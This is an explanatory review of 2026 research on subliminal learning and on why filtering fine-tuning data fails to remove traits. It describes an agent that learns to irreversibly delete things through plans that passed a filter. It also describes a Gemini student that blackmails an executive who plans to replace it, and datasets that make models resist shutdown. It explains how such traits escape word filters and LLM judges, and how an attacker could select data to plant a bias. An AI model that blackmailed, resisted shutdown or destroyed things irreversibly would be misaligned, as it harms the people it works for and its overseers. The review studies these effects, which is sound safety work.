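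Many of the datasets look like normal assistant training data. In one, users ask everyday questions that have nothing to do with distress, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. A model that compared the datasets for naturalness rated many of them as highly as a real fine-tuning collection, and rated the original insecure-code data much lower.

The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so the collection cannot show how common such data is in practice. The effects were often small, and some did not reappear when the researchers trained the same model again. The researchers found the datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of them also affected all five other models they tried, which had up to 14 billion parameters. Among the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, this figure fell to 53%.

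Ye and colleagues then asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. They could look at all the examples in a dataset, and spent a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset. Most datasets caused more than one behaviour, so a prediction counted as correct if it named any behaviour the dataset caused.

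| Predictions | Any behaviour the dataset caused | The behaviour the search had aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance, while the frontier model did much better. But the model's 86% overstates its skill, because when it did not name the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets happened to cause. Giving that answer every time would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers did. The second column is a better measure of skill, and the model still clearly outperformed the researchers on it.

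A developer would not have a list of eight behaviours to pick from. In a harder version of the test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 examples from each dataset and asked it to name four possible side effects without a list to choose from. For 19% of the full collection, none of its four guesses matched the behaviour the search had aimed for. This suggests that a capable model can often identify the risk when it considers a dataset as a whole, even if every example would pass a filter. But every dataset in the collection had a known side effect, and the test did not measure how often the model would give false warnings about ordinary data.

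## Do a teacher model's traits survive when its outputs are cleaned?

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from a teacher model to a student model through data in which a person can find no trace of it, whereas a careful reader could notice nineteenth-century bird names. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025 and described it in *Nature* the following year.

### From a list of numbers to a favourite animal

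Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the basic procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell the teacher model that it loves cats, thinks about them all the time and should fill its answers with that love. They then ask it for something unrelated, such as more random numbers to follow "378, 232, 489, 550". A filter discards every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. Finally, they ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

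According to the press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026), Cloud and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and traits such as a love of owls or of a particular tree. The student models named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students whose teacher had no favourite. Code written by the teacher had a similar effect. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the teacher's step-by-step reasoning about maths problems did too.

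Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned teachers to be broadly misaligned and had them write number lists. They filtered out numbers with negative associations, like those in Betley and colleagues' dataset, but students trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers. A news report used one of these answers as its headline, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026).

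The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, which suggests that the signal depends on how that particular model works. If the lists contained a coded message about owls, another capable model should have been able to learn from it too.

### How general is the effect?

In 2026, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment with three smaller models (*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*). They found the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker effect in Gemma 3 4B, and almost none in Ministral 8B. They don't know why Ministral differs.

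Some preferences transferred to Qwen students with large effects. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Preferences for politicians generally transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, and students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, but more weakly than numbers.

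The researchers then tried to detect the trait in the data by training a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from an ordinary teacher's. Given one list of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Both teachers favoured the same numbers, such as 123 and 678. The effect grew stronger when the researchers restricted the lists to single digits. They had expected shorter numbers to carry less of the trait, since they leave the teacher fewer choices.

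*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight more kinds of training task, but its strength varied widely. When the teacher wrote summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did. So a developer cannot assume that a model-written dataset will pass on a given trait.

### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

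Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and teacher start with the same weights, a small enough training step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any data does not move the student away from the teacher.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Suppose both models start with weights *θ*₀, and training on the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δₜ. Choose any inputs, such as requests for numbers. Let *J* be a table of how much each output for those inputs changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then shift by about *J*Δₜ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

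Δₛ = *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δₜ,

where *η* is the learning rate, a positive number that sets the size of the step. To compare the two directions, multiply the changes weight by weight and add the results:

Δₜ · Δₛ = *η* ‖*J*Δₜ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step either points at least partly towards the teacher or is perpendicular to that direction. It is perpendicular only if training on the trait left the teacher's outputs for these inputs unchanged.

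For example, suppose a teacher model has two weights, and learning to love owls changed them by (0.3, −0.1). For one number prompt, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output has changed by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. To copy that change, the student moves in the direction 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.1, 0.2). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two changes is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, which is positive, so the student's overall change is still partly in the teacher's direction.

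A second prompt's output rises by 2 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. The teacher's output on this prompt has changed by 0.7, which adds 0.7 × (2, −1) = (1.4, −0.7) to the student's direction. The total is (1.5, −0.5), exactly five times the teacher's change, so training on two prompts unrelated to owls moves the student directly toward the owl-loving weights.

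Madl (2026) notes in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the theorem shows whether a trait can transfer but not how much of it will. The theorem also covers only one small training step, whereas real training takes many, and *J* changes between them. In Zhang and Chen's small networks, students learned more as the teacher moved away from the starting point, then less as it moved further.

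Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps. They used a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to recognise digits, then trained the student to copy only the three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. On 78% of the training steps, copying the teacher also pushed the student towards recognising digits. The push was tiny (the average cosine between the two directions was 0.0075), but when the researchers removed this push from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still copied the extra outputs just as well.

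Random noise works better than real images in this experiment. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because noise activates all parts of the network, so the student's corrections reach the parts that recognise digits. Meaningless data can therefore carry a teacher's traits particularly well.

The theorem is also hard to apply to the owl experiment, because the owl-loving teacher differs from the student only in its instructions. Their weights are the same, so Δₜ is zero. The theorem fits the fine-tuned, misaligned teachers better. Filtering makes it harder still to apply, because the student then imitates only the teacher outputs that passed the filter.

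The theorem also does not show that transfer requires a shared starting point. Madl trained students to match a teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, but left one name, such as a brand, out of the training. The students' probability of producing the missing name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original level, and this did not depend on shared starting weights. The teacher had also raised the probabilities of related words, and learning to match those raised the name's probability too.

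### A shift inside the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how a mere instruction could leave a trait in the numbers. On their account, the instruction pushes the teacher's activations in one direction, much like the steering in the 4chan experiment. To find this direction, or steering vector, they averaged the effect of the cat instruction on the teacher's activations, *h*, over many number prompts, *x*:

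*v* = average of [*h*(cat instruction, *x*) − *h*(neutral instruction, *x*)].

As the student trained on the numbers, its activations shifted more and more in the direction of *v*, while a control student's activations barely did. The researchers then removed *v* from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, but left the instruction in place. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost no preference for cats. Undoing the shift in a student that already had the preference removed more than half of that preference.

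Adding *v* to a model therefore seems to make it talk about cats and also slightly change unrelated choices, such as which number comes next. A filter removes the talk about cats but leaves the altered numbers. To reproduce those numbers, the student learns something close to *v*, which then makes it talk about cats. Students even learned random vectors that have no meaning.

This explains why preferences for some animals don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested in Qwen (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), neither adding the vector directly nor training on the numbers made the model prefer the animal. It also explains why the student usually has to be the same model as the teacher, because the effect of *v* on number choices varies between models. Steering the model OLMo 3 with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written with the same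 trait.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports this part of the explanation. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The noise has no meaning, but it may give the two models more peculiarities in common.

Earlier work found the signal at "divergence tokens", places where teachers with different favourites would choose different next numbers. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that skipping these tokens in training largely suppresses the effect. But finding them requires knowing what the other teachers would have written, which cannot be determined from the text alone.

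Blank and colleagues don't claim that a single vector explains everything. Adding the student's vector to the original Qwen did not fully reproduce the preference for cats, and their results were less clear when they trained Qwen for ten passes through the data instead of two.

### An artifact of one training method?

Nief and colleagues are more sceptical about the effect's importance. Most experiments on open-weight models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. The add-on's rank controls how many independent changes it can make. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they trained all the weights in the three models they tried.

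The preference also depended heavily on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's standard opening instruction in every example. The student mentioned wolves 50% of the time when the test questions included that instruction. Without it, the student mentioned them 13% of the time, slightly above the 9% measured before training. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to transmit behaviour.

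These results are somewhat reassuring about pretraining, which updates all the weights, but less so about fine-tuning, where LoRA is common and an assistant may well have the same opening instruction in training and in use. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the original GPT-4.1 results depended on LoRA. In the digit experiment, the effect does appear when the student trains all its weights.

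### Paraphrases with the same meaning

Training assistants on text that another model has rewritten is common, unlike training them on random numbers. Gisler and colleagues tested whether a preference could pass through paraphrases. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and then to rewrite 1,000 sentences without changing their meaning. The sentences were on other subjects, such as how microscopes magnify small objects.

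A second model, GPT-4o mini, scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95. They also removed any that contained words connected with the animal. A different judge rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases it was given in a sample check. The researchers then fine-tuned students on 10,000 paraphrases and compared them with students of a teacher that had no favourite animal.

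| Teacher's favourite | Increase with unrelated sentences | Increase with hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (could be chance) | – |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | – |

For the last column, the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted the animal it preferred, including one that calls dolphins "vicious bullies". Students of the teacher that preferred dolphins still came to prefer them too. Frequent mentions of dolphins cannot explain this, because an ordinary teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences did not significantly increase the preference. The teacher also rarely softened the insults. In the samples flagged by the second judge, the researchers found only seven dolphin paraphrases that softened or reversed the insult, about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases.

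An LLM judge that checks meaning should pass these sentences, and one that checks for hostility to dolphins would get the direction of the effect wrong. However, only two of the five animals transferred strongly, no human checked that the paraphrases were faithful, and the teacher and student were always the same model. The results still raise a question about projects such as Safety Pretraining, in which Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful pages, because rewriting can remove the harm from a page while adding traces of the model that rewrote it.

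### An agent that learns to delete

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) studied a dangerous trait rather than a harmless one such as a favourite animal. The trait was an AI agent's tendency to delete things when it could archive or review them instead.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response, such as removing a spam account. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. A lexical filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, including "delet*", "wipe", "trash" and "clean". They then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

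They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, and gave it four destructive tools and ten harmless ones. They recorded its first action, ignoring preparatory steps such as looking up information. They trained the student three times and tested each version five times on every task, for a total of 1,500 trials. The student's first action was destructive in 35.5% of them, compared with 1.2% for Llama before training.

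The researchers used two controls to measure how much of this came from the teacher's tendency to delete. One student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. Another learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the original teacher, in the same format, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. The researchers also built a version of the test in which the agent could act for up to eight turns and its actions changed a simulated system.

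| Model | Destructive first, one turn | Destructive first, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student, random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student, same-format teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student, deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the one-turn test, both controls scored higher than the original model, so training on short, decisive plans accounts for part of the effect. When agents could investigate before acting, the controls' first choices returned almost to normal. Those of the deleting teacher's student did not, and about a third of its episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed. The 20-point gap between its first choices and those of the same-format control is the best evidence that the trait itself transferred.

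Results varied greatly between training runs, which the average does not show. In the one-turn test, the three students chose destruction first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. Three runs are enough to show that transfer can happen, but too few to predict how strong it will be.

The trait also seemed to transfer from Llama to a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. But one of the three students fell well below the starting figure. The researchers also ran no same-format control for this pair, so the increase could be a general effect of training on short plans.

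Two tests with shell commands gave weaker evidence. In one, the teacher habitually used the command chmod to fix file permissions, and the filter discarded every example that mentioned chmod. A Llama student then used chmod first on 30% of tasks, up from 5%, but the test had only 20 tasks. In TerminalBench, a more realistic test, the student set dangerously open permissions first on two of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions. The researchers do not rely on this result.

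The students' scores on general knowledge and maths stayed close to the original model's. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, they violated the ban 0–3% of the time in almost every condition. A developer who tested only forbidden actions could therefore miss the change.

Dang and colleagues also tried an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-14B. They told it to reject any plan that even hinted at disposing of something, and to reject when unsure. It rejected all five destructive plans that they had written without filtered words, and it accepted three harmless ones. Of the 1,200 plans that had passed the word filter, it removed one, a call to a tool named "purge_records" that the filter's patterns had missed.

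The new students chose destruction first in 41.8% of trials, up from 35.5%, so the judge clearly did not prevent the transfer. The increase doesn't mean that the judge strengthened it, though. Deleting the single plan moved one student from 8.8% to 27.8%, which mostly shows how unstable these results are.

### When the filter itself carries a signal

A filter changes the mix of examples in a dataset as well as the wording. Dang and colleagues give an example in which the task is to record the outcome of an incident review. The deleting teacher's plan was to delete the review file, so the filter removed the plan, which left the dataset with one fewer example of how to handle an incident review.

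Suppose 100 of 400 tasks involve outdated files. A cautious teacher archives the file in all 100, while a deleting teacher archives it in 20 and deletes it in 80. If a filter removes the 80 deletions, only 20 of the deleting teacher's remaining 320 plans archive an outdated file, or 6%, compared with 25% of the cautious teacher's plans. Each surviving plan is harmless, but the student gets far less practice at archiving. Checking the surviving plans one at a time cannot reveal this gap, because it comes from the plans that were removed.

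Dang and colleagues' three main training runs fit this idea.

| Training run | Plans kept (of 400) | Tasks still represented (of 60) | Student destructive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 | 22 | 59.8% |
| Second | 245 | 52 | 8.8% |
| Third | 127 | 38 | 37.8% |

The filter removed at most three of the control teachers' plans in any run. The more plans it removed, the more destructive the student became. The same pattern appeared in eight of ten sets of runs, but this could be chance (*p* = 0.109). A simpler explanation is that a teacher with a stronger tendency to delete writes more plans that the filter removes, and may also pass on more of the trait by some other route.

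The trait also transferred in larger models when the filter kept most of the plans, which is evidence that selection was not the whole cause. The share of trials in which the student chose destruction first rose from 3.8% to 33.1% with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 6.6% to 22.8% with the 32-billion-parameter one. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the trait.

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) show that leaving selected numbers out of training can give a model a preference, even without a teacher model. A computer program generated lists of random numbers from 0 to 999, and the researchers first trained Llama 3.2 1B on all of them. They then estimated how much each number in the lists pushed the model towards or away from naming elephants as its favourite animal. Finally, they trained a fresh copy on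 the same lists, keeping every number in the text but not training the model to predict the 27% that pushed hardest against elephants.

The untrained model named elephants 17% of the time, and the trained model named them 80% of the time. Skipping numbers at random had almost no effect on this rate, while skipping the most pro-elephant numbers reduced it almost to zero. The same training method also raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but it barely changed the rate for polar bears.

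Long and Paulo say they are unsure of the cause, but a simple example shows how this might work. Suppose 500 numbers each push the model one unit towards elephants, and another 500 each push it one unit away. Training on all 1,000 has no overall effect. If the researchers leave out 270 of the second group, the remaining numbers push the model 270 units towards elephants, although each one is as random as before.

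The same sum explains why an ordinary filter is unlikely to do this by accident. The numbers it removed would have to match the pushes, which Long and Paulo had to calculate for a particular model. The best numbers to skip differed between models and even between training runs of the same model. When the researchers estimated the pushes on the original model, before it had trained on any numbers, skipping those that pushed against elephants raised the rate only to between 25% and 28%.

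However, an attacker could make the calculation on purpose. Blank and colleagues mention a related method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, which selects part of an existing dataset so that a student trained on it acquires a bias that the full dataset did not have. A filter for a teacher's trait falls between random removal and deliberate selection. It removes examples because they express the trait, so its removals are not random with respect to that trait. Experiments are needed to determine whether these removals push the student towards the trait or away from it, and Dang and colleagues' results don't settle the question.

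### Does such data imply anything?

The experiments with numbers and faithful paraphrases have little to do with implied intent, so they should not count against a filter's recall. A filter that passes an owl-loving teacher's numbers has not missed any implied intent.

The deletion experiment is less clear-cut. One plan that passed the filter uses a reporting tool to record the results of a load test, and nobody could infer a preference for deletion from that. The actions in the filtered plans also tended to be slightly less consequential than those in the same-format control, so a student model that copied them should have become more cautious.

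The deleting teacher's plans might well look hasty to a person. They were 9 to 14 words long and usually contained one action, whereas the original model wrote about 65 words and used three or four tools. The control students, which learned from plans in the same style, also became more destructive when they had to act at once. A reader could have noticed the style behind that part of the effect, though a judge looking for destructive intent had no reason to flag it. The rest of the effect, which remained when the agents had time to investigate, has no known sign in the text.

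To guard against traits that leave no such sign, Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly. A company can do this when it distils its own models, but rarely when it trains on text from the open web.

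## Why has filtering failed to remove traits from real assistant training?

When researchers train a model on insecure code or on a deleting teacher's plans, they know which data may cause a bad habit because they added it themselves. A company's SFT data mixes chat, maths, programming and safety examples from many sources, so if the finished assistant has a bad habit, nobody knows at first which examples taught it. In 2026, two teams working with data much like that of real assistants deleted the examples that displayed a habit and trained again, but in most cases the habit stayed.

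SFT is a sensible stage to examine, at least for Google's models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through only pretraining and Gemini's SFT. Both versions of the models behaved much alike on tests of refusal, cheating at programming tasks and ethical dilemmas, so later stages such as reinforcement learning had changed little. The comparison can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, because every model had both. The researchers don't extend the finding to other companies' models.

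### Three traits in Gemini

In June 2026, Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind published an informal study of three traits that Gemini has after SFT and other models lack. One is negative emotion, which they measured by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong and having an LLM judge rate the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. Another is date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026. They measured this by giving it 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counting how often it expressed doubt in its reasoning or its answer.

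They also tested for blackmail with a modified version of a well-known scenario in which an AI agent reads a company's email and finds a secret it could use against an executive who plans to replace it. They call the scenario highly contrived, but it is still a useful test of filtering because ordinary SFT data probably contains little blackmail for a filter to remove.

Engels and Nanda listed seven reasons why deleting examples might fail to remove such traits. They fall into five groups.

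| Explanation | How the trait would survive |
|---|---|
| Mild versions | The filter removes clear examples but misses faint ones, and the model generalises from those |
| Subliminal learning | The teacher's answers carry the trait in a form unrelated to their meaning |
| An inferred persona | The remaining answers still suggest an assistant with the trait, either one that the model read about in pretraining or one that it pieces together from the SFT data |
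| Choice of prompts | The prompts don't cover the behaviour, so the model falls back on pretraining, or the prompts themselves push it in an odd direction |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would produce an assistant with the trait |

To choose between these explanations, the researchers had to vary the prompts and the answers separately.

### Same prompts, different teacher

The researchers used OLMo 3, an open model with public training data, as a comparison. OLMo shows none of the three traits after its own SFT. They took 10,000 random prompts from OLMo's SFT data and prepared four sets of answers. Two other open models had written the original set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the other three. The researchers then trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set and tested the resulting models.

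The student doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when trained on OLMo's original answers. The results with Kimi's and GLM's answers followed the same pattern. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same each time, so the difference in these two traits must come from the answers.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to OLMo's, and the source of the answers made little difference. The trait may come from gaps in Gemini's prompts, or Gemini's teacher may give frustrated answers only to kinds of prompts that OLMo's set lacks. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because Gemini trained on OLMo's data showed more negative emotion than OLMo trained on the same data.

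The three traits did not rise and fall together, as they should have if the student had simply learned "I am Gemini" and adopted everything it had read about Gemini. This weakens that form of the persona explanation.

OLMo almost never recognised that it had an opportunity for blackmail, so it may have behaved well because it was not capable enough to behave badly. This is less of a problem for the comparison between sets of answers, since the student was Gemini every time.

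### Deleting an answer and replacing it

Engels and Nanda next looked for the answers responsible. They had an LLM judge mark the prompts where Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date (734 of the 10,000) and those where either answer involved role-play (540). For each group, they tried both replacing Gemini's answers with OLMo's and, separately, deleting the prompts.

Replacing the answers that mentioned dates removed date confusion, and replacing the role-play answers removed blackmail, even though more than 90% of the training data still came from Gemini. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Gemini's answers to these small groups of prompts were also enough to produce the traits when the rest of the answers came from OLMo.

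As a toy example of how this is possible, suppose the way a model talks about dates is a weighted average of the answers it was trained on. Answers that mention dates have a total weight of 9, and all other answers have a total weight of 1. Gemini's answers score 1 for date confusion, and OLMo's score 0.

| Answers that mention dates | All other answers | Toy calculation | Date confusion in the experiment |
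|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | (9 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 1 | Present |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | (9 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 0.1 | Removed |
| Deleted | Gemini's | (1 × 1) / 1 = 1 | Almost unchanged |
| Gemini's | OLMo's | (9 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.9 | Present |

After the deletion, the model has no direct evidence about how to discuss dates, so it extrapolates from Gemini's other answers, which push it toward the same behaviour as the deleted ones. Engels and Nanda describe this as adjacent behaviour leaking in to fill the gap. The toy model also fits their finding that date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share when they mixed the two sets of answers at random. But the toy model assumes that the other answers carry some of the trait, and it can't explain how.

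The source of the blackmail was harder to identify. Engels and Nanda suggest that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that a student model that learns to play roles will also play the blackmailer. Someone filtering for blackmail would have no reason to check harmless role-play, and Engels and Nanda themselves found the connection by guessing. They also tried three other groups of prompts, including one of refusals. None affected date confusion more than its size would suggest, but nearly all affected blackmail. In one run, blackmail increased even when they used Gemini's answers to only 89 prompts, all of which one of the models had refused, and OLMo's answers to the rest.

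Replacing an example is a bigger intervention than deleting it, because it also adds an example of different behaviour. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared the two more precisely by returning to data with a known fault. The training set for Qwen2.5-14B was half bad medical advice (6,849 answers) and half ordinary chat. Epifano either deleted a random selection of the bad answers or had another model correct them, then measured how often the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

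| Share of bad answers treated | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad advice barely helped, probably because all the remaining medical answers were bad. Correcting half of the bad answers instead gave the model as many good medical answers as bad ones. The correct content seems to matter more than the change of wording, because paraphrasing a tenth of the bad answers without correcting them brought no clear improvement. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding correct answers to new medical questions was about half as effective as correction. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the difference at 10% could be chance, but Epifano found the same advantage for correction at 25% with a second model and with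 bad financial advice.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found a similar contrast in four open models. They studied how models decline to answer questions that have no known answer, and used an attribution method to select the 2.5% of SFT examples with the most estimated influence on this behaviour. Deleting these examples, or counting them twice, had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their answers shifted the behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. So a method can identify influential examples even when deleting them has little effect.

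### Could the traits have passed subliminally?

Engels and Nanda argue that subliminal learning does not explain their results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different random weights. The theorem about subliminal learning assumes shared starting weights, but it doesn't rule out transfer without them.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested for such transfer in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using number lists from small models that favoured an animal. They counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. Most of their comparisons used Pythia, a family of open research models.

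| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between models with different starting weights is therefore possible but usually weak. There were exceptions, including an increase of 61 points, the largest in the third row. Two Gemini models may also have more in common than two unrelated models, since they probably share much of their pretraining data.

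Full answers can transfer a disposition from one model to another more strongly than these number lists did. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of human harm for the sake of a business goal, and another copy to avoid it. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers to train IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Granite chose the safer option in 52% of test scenarios after training on the cautious copy's answers, and in 28% after training on the other copy's. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the copies answering the questions were versions of a Mistral model.

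In this experiment, Tang and Yen also had another model rewrite the teachers' answers, but the difference between the students remained, and some rewriters added a shift of their own. Engels and Nanda's replacements came from models that answered the prompts afresh, so they did not inherit Gemini's reasoning or wording. However, a developer who replaces answers this way still has to find a teacher whose own habits are acceptable.

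The date prompts are better evidence against subliminal learning than the starting weights are. The 734 answers that mentioned dates mattered far more than the others, whereas any 734 answers should matter about equally if the trait were hidden in Gemini's text regardless of its meaning. That leaves mild versions of the trait and an inferred persona as the main explanations for these two traits, and Engels and Nanda say they can't tell which is responsible. Both could be, since a student might learn to doubt dates mainly from answers about dates but infer the same doubt from a generally suspicious manner when those answers are missing.

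### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

In another 2026 project, supervised by Engels and Nanda, Rosser and Lee tried to find the responsible examples one by one. They started from the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that concentrates on maths, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They needed to retrain the model many times, so they used LoRA and a 1% sample of OLMo's SFT data, about 25,000 documents.

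The experiment covered seven behaviours that were more common after SFT: using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's views, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere. Each was tested with 100 questions, and an LLM judge scored the answers.

For each behaviour, the researchers ranked all the documents by how much each seemed to contribute to it, using several training data attribution methods. These ranged from an LLM judge that read every document to calculations based on the model's activations and gradients. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared it with models trained with the same number of documents removed at random.

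Targeted removal generally did no better than random removal for six of the seven behaviours. The random comparison is needed because deleting enough data weakens every effect of training. For example, the model presented both sides less often as the researchers deleted more of the documents that the judge had linked to that behaviour, but the decline was just as fast when they deleted documents at random. One method appeared to greatly reduce the mention of ethical frameworks, but that training run had barely produced an assistant, and the model scored like the mid-trained one on all the other behaviours too.

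When Rosser and Lee mixed harmful financial advice into ordinary chat data, the better methods did find most of it, and removing it nearly eliminated the resulting misalignment.

### A rare phrase and an easy pattern

The obvious examples of a trait may matter little, as with the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2% of the documents, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", and about 300 contain "feeling" at all. Rosser and Lee removed some 2,500 documents ranked highest by estimated influence, and the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. The 2,500 may not have included all 50 of those documents, but only a very poor ranking would have missed most of them.

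Bold text is even easier to find, because the training data marks it with double asterisks. The researchers deleted all the markers and kept the words, which is equivalent to a lexical filter with perfect recall for the pattern itself. This did not reduce the share of answers in which the trained model used bold.

This can be reconciled with the evidence that changing an answer works better than deleting it. The edit left nearly all of each answer as it was, including any short headings and lists that a model might have learned elsewhere to print in bold. Engels and Nanda instead replaced whole answers with another model's, which changed the style of the answers along with the trait.

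Rosser and Lee also trained one model only on programming problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Six of the seven behaviours still appeared, although bold text and the validation of feelings were weaker than after training on the full sample. The model trained only on programming leaned liberal and presented both sides of an issue, even though a filter for political opinions would have removed almost nothing from its training data.

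### Taught or brought out?

Rosser and Lee's preferred explanation is that SFT mostly elicits these behaviours rather than teaching them. By the end of mid-training, the model has seen a lot of text in the style of an AI assistant, some of it from a collection that OLMo's developers later reused to build the SFT data. SFT then makes the model act as an assistant consistently, which also brings out the assistant's habits. Almost any assistant data could have this effect, so it makes little difference which documents a filter removes.

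They tested this by looking for the behaviours in the mid-trained model, which often loses track of the question. In one test, they started its reasoning with "Okay," and counted only replies usable as an assistant's answer. The difference from the SFT model disappeared for some behaviours, but part of it remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusing.

In the other test, the researchers cut off an SFT model's answer just before the behaviour appeared and had each model continue it. The mid-trained model also showed most of the behaviours. The researchers concluded that SFT had taught the model only to refuse and to validate feelings.

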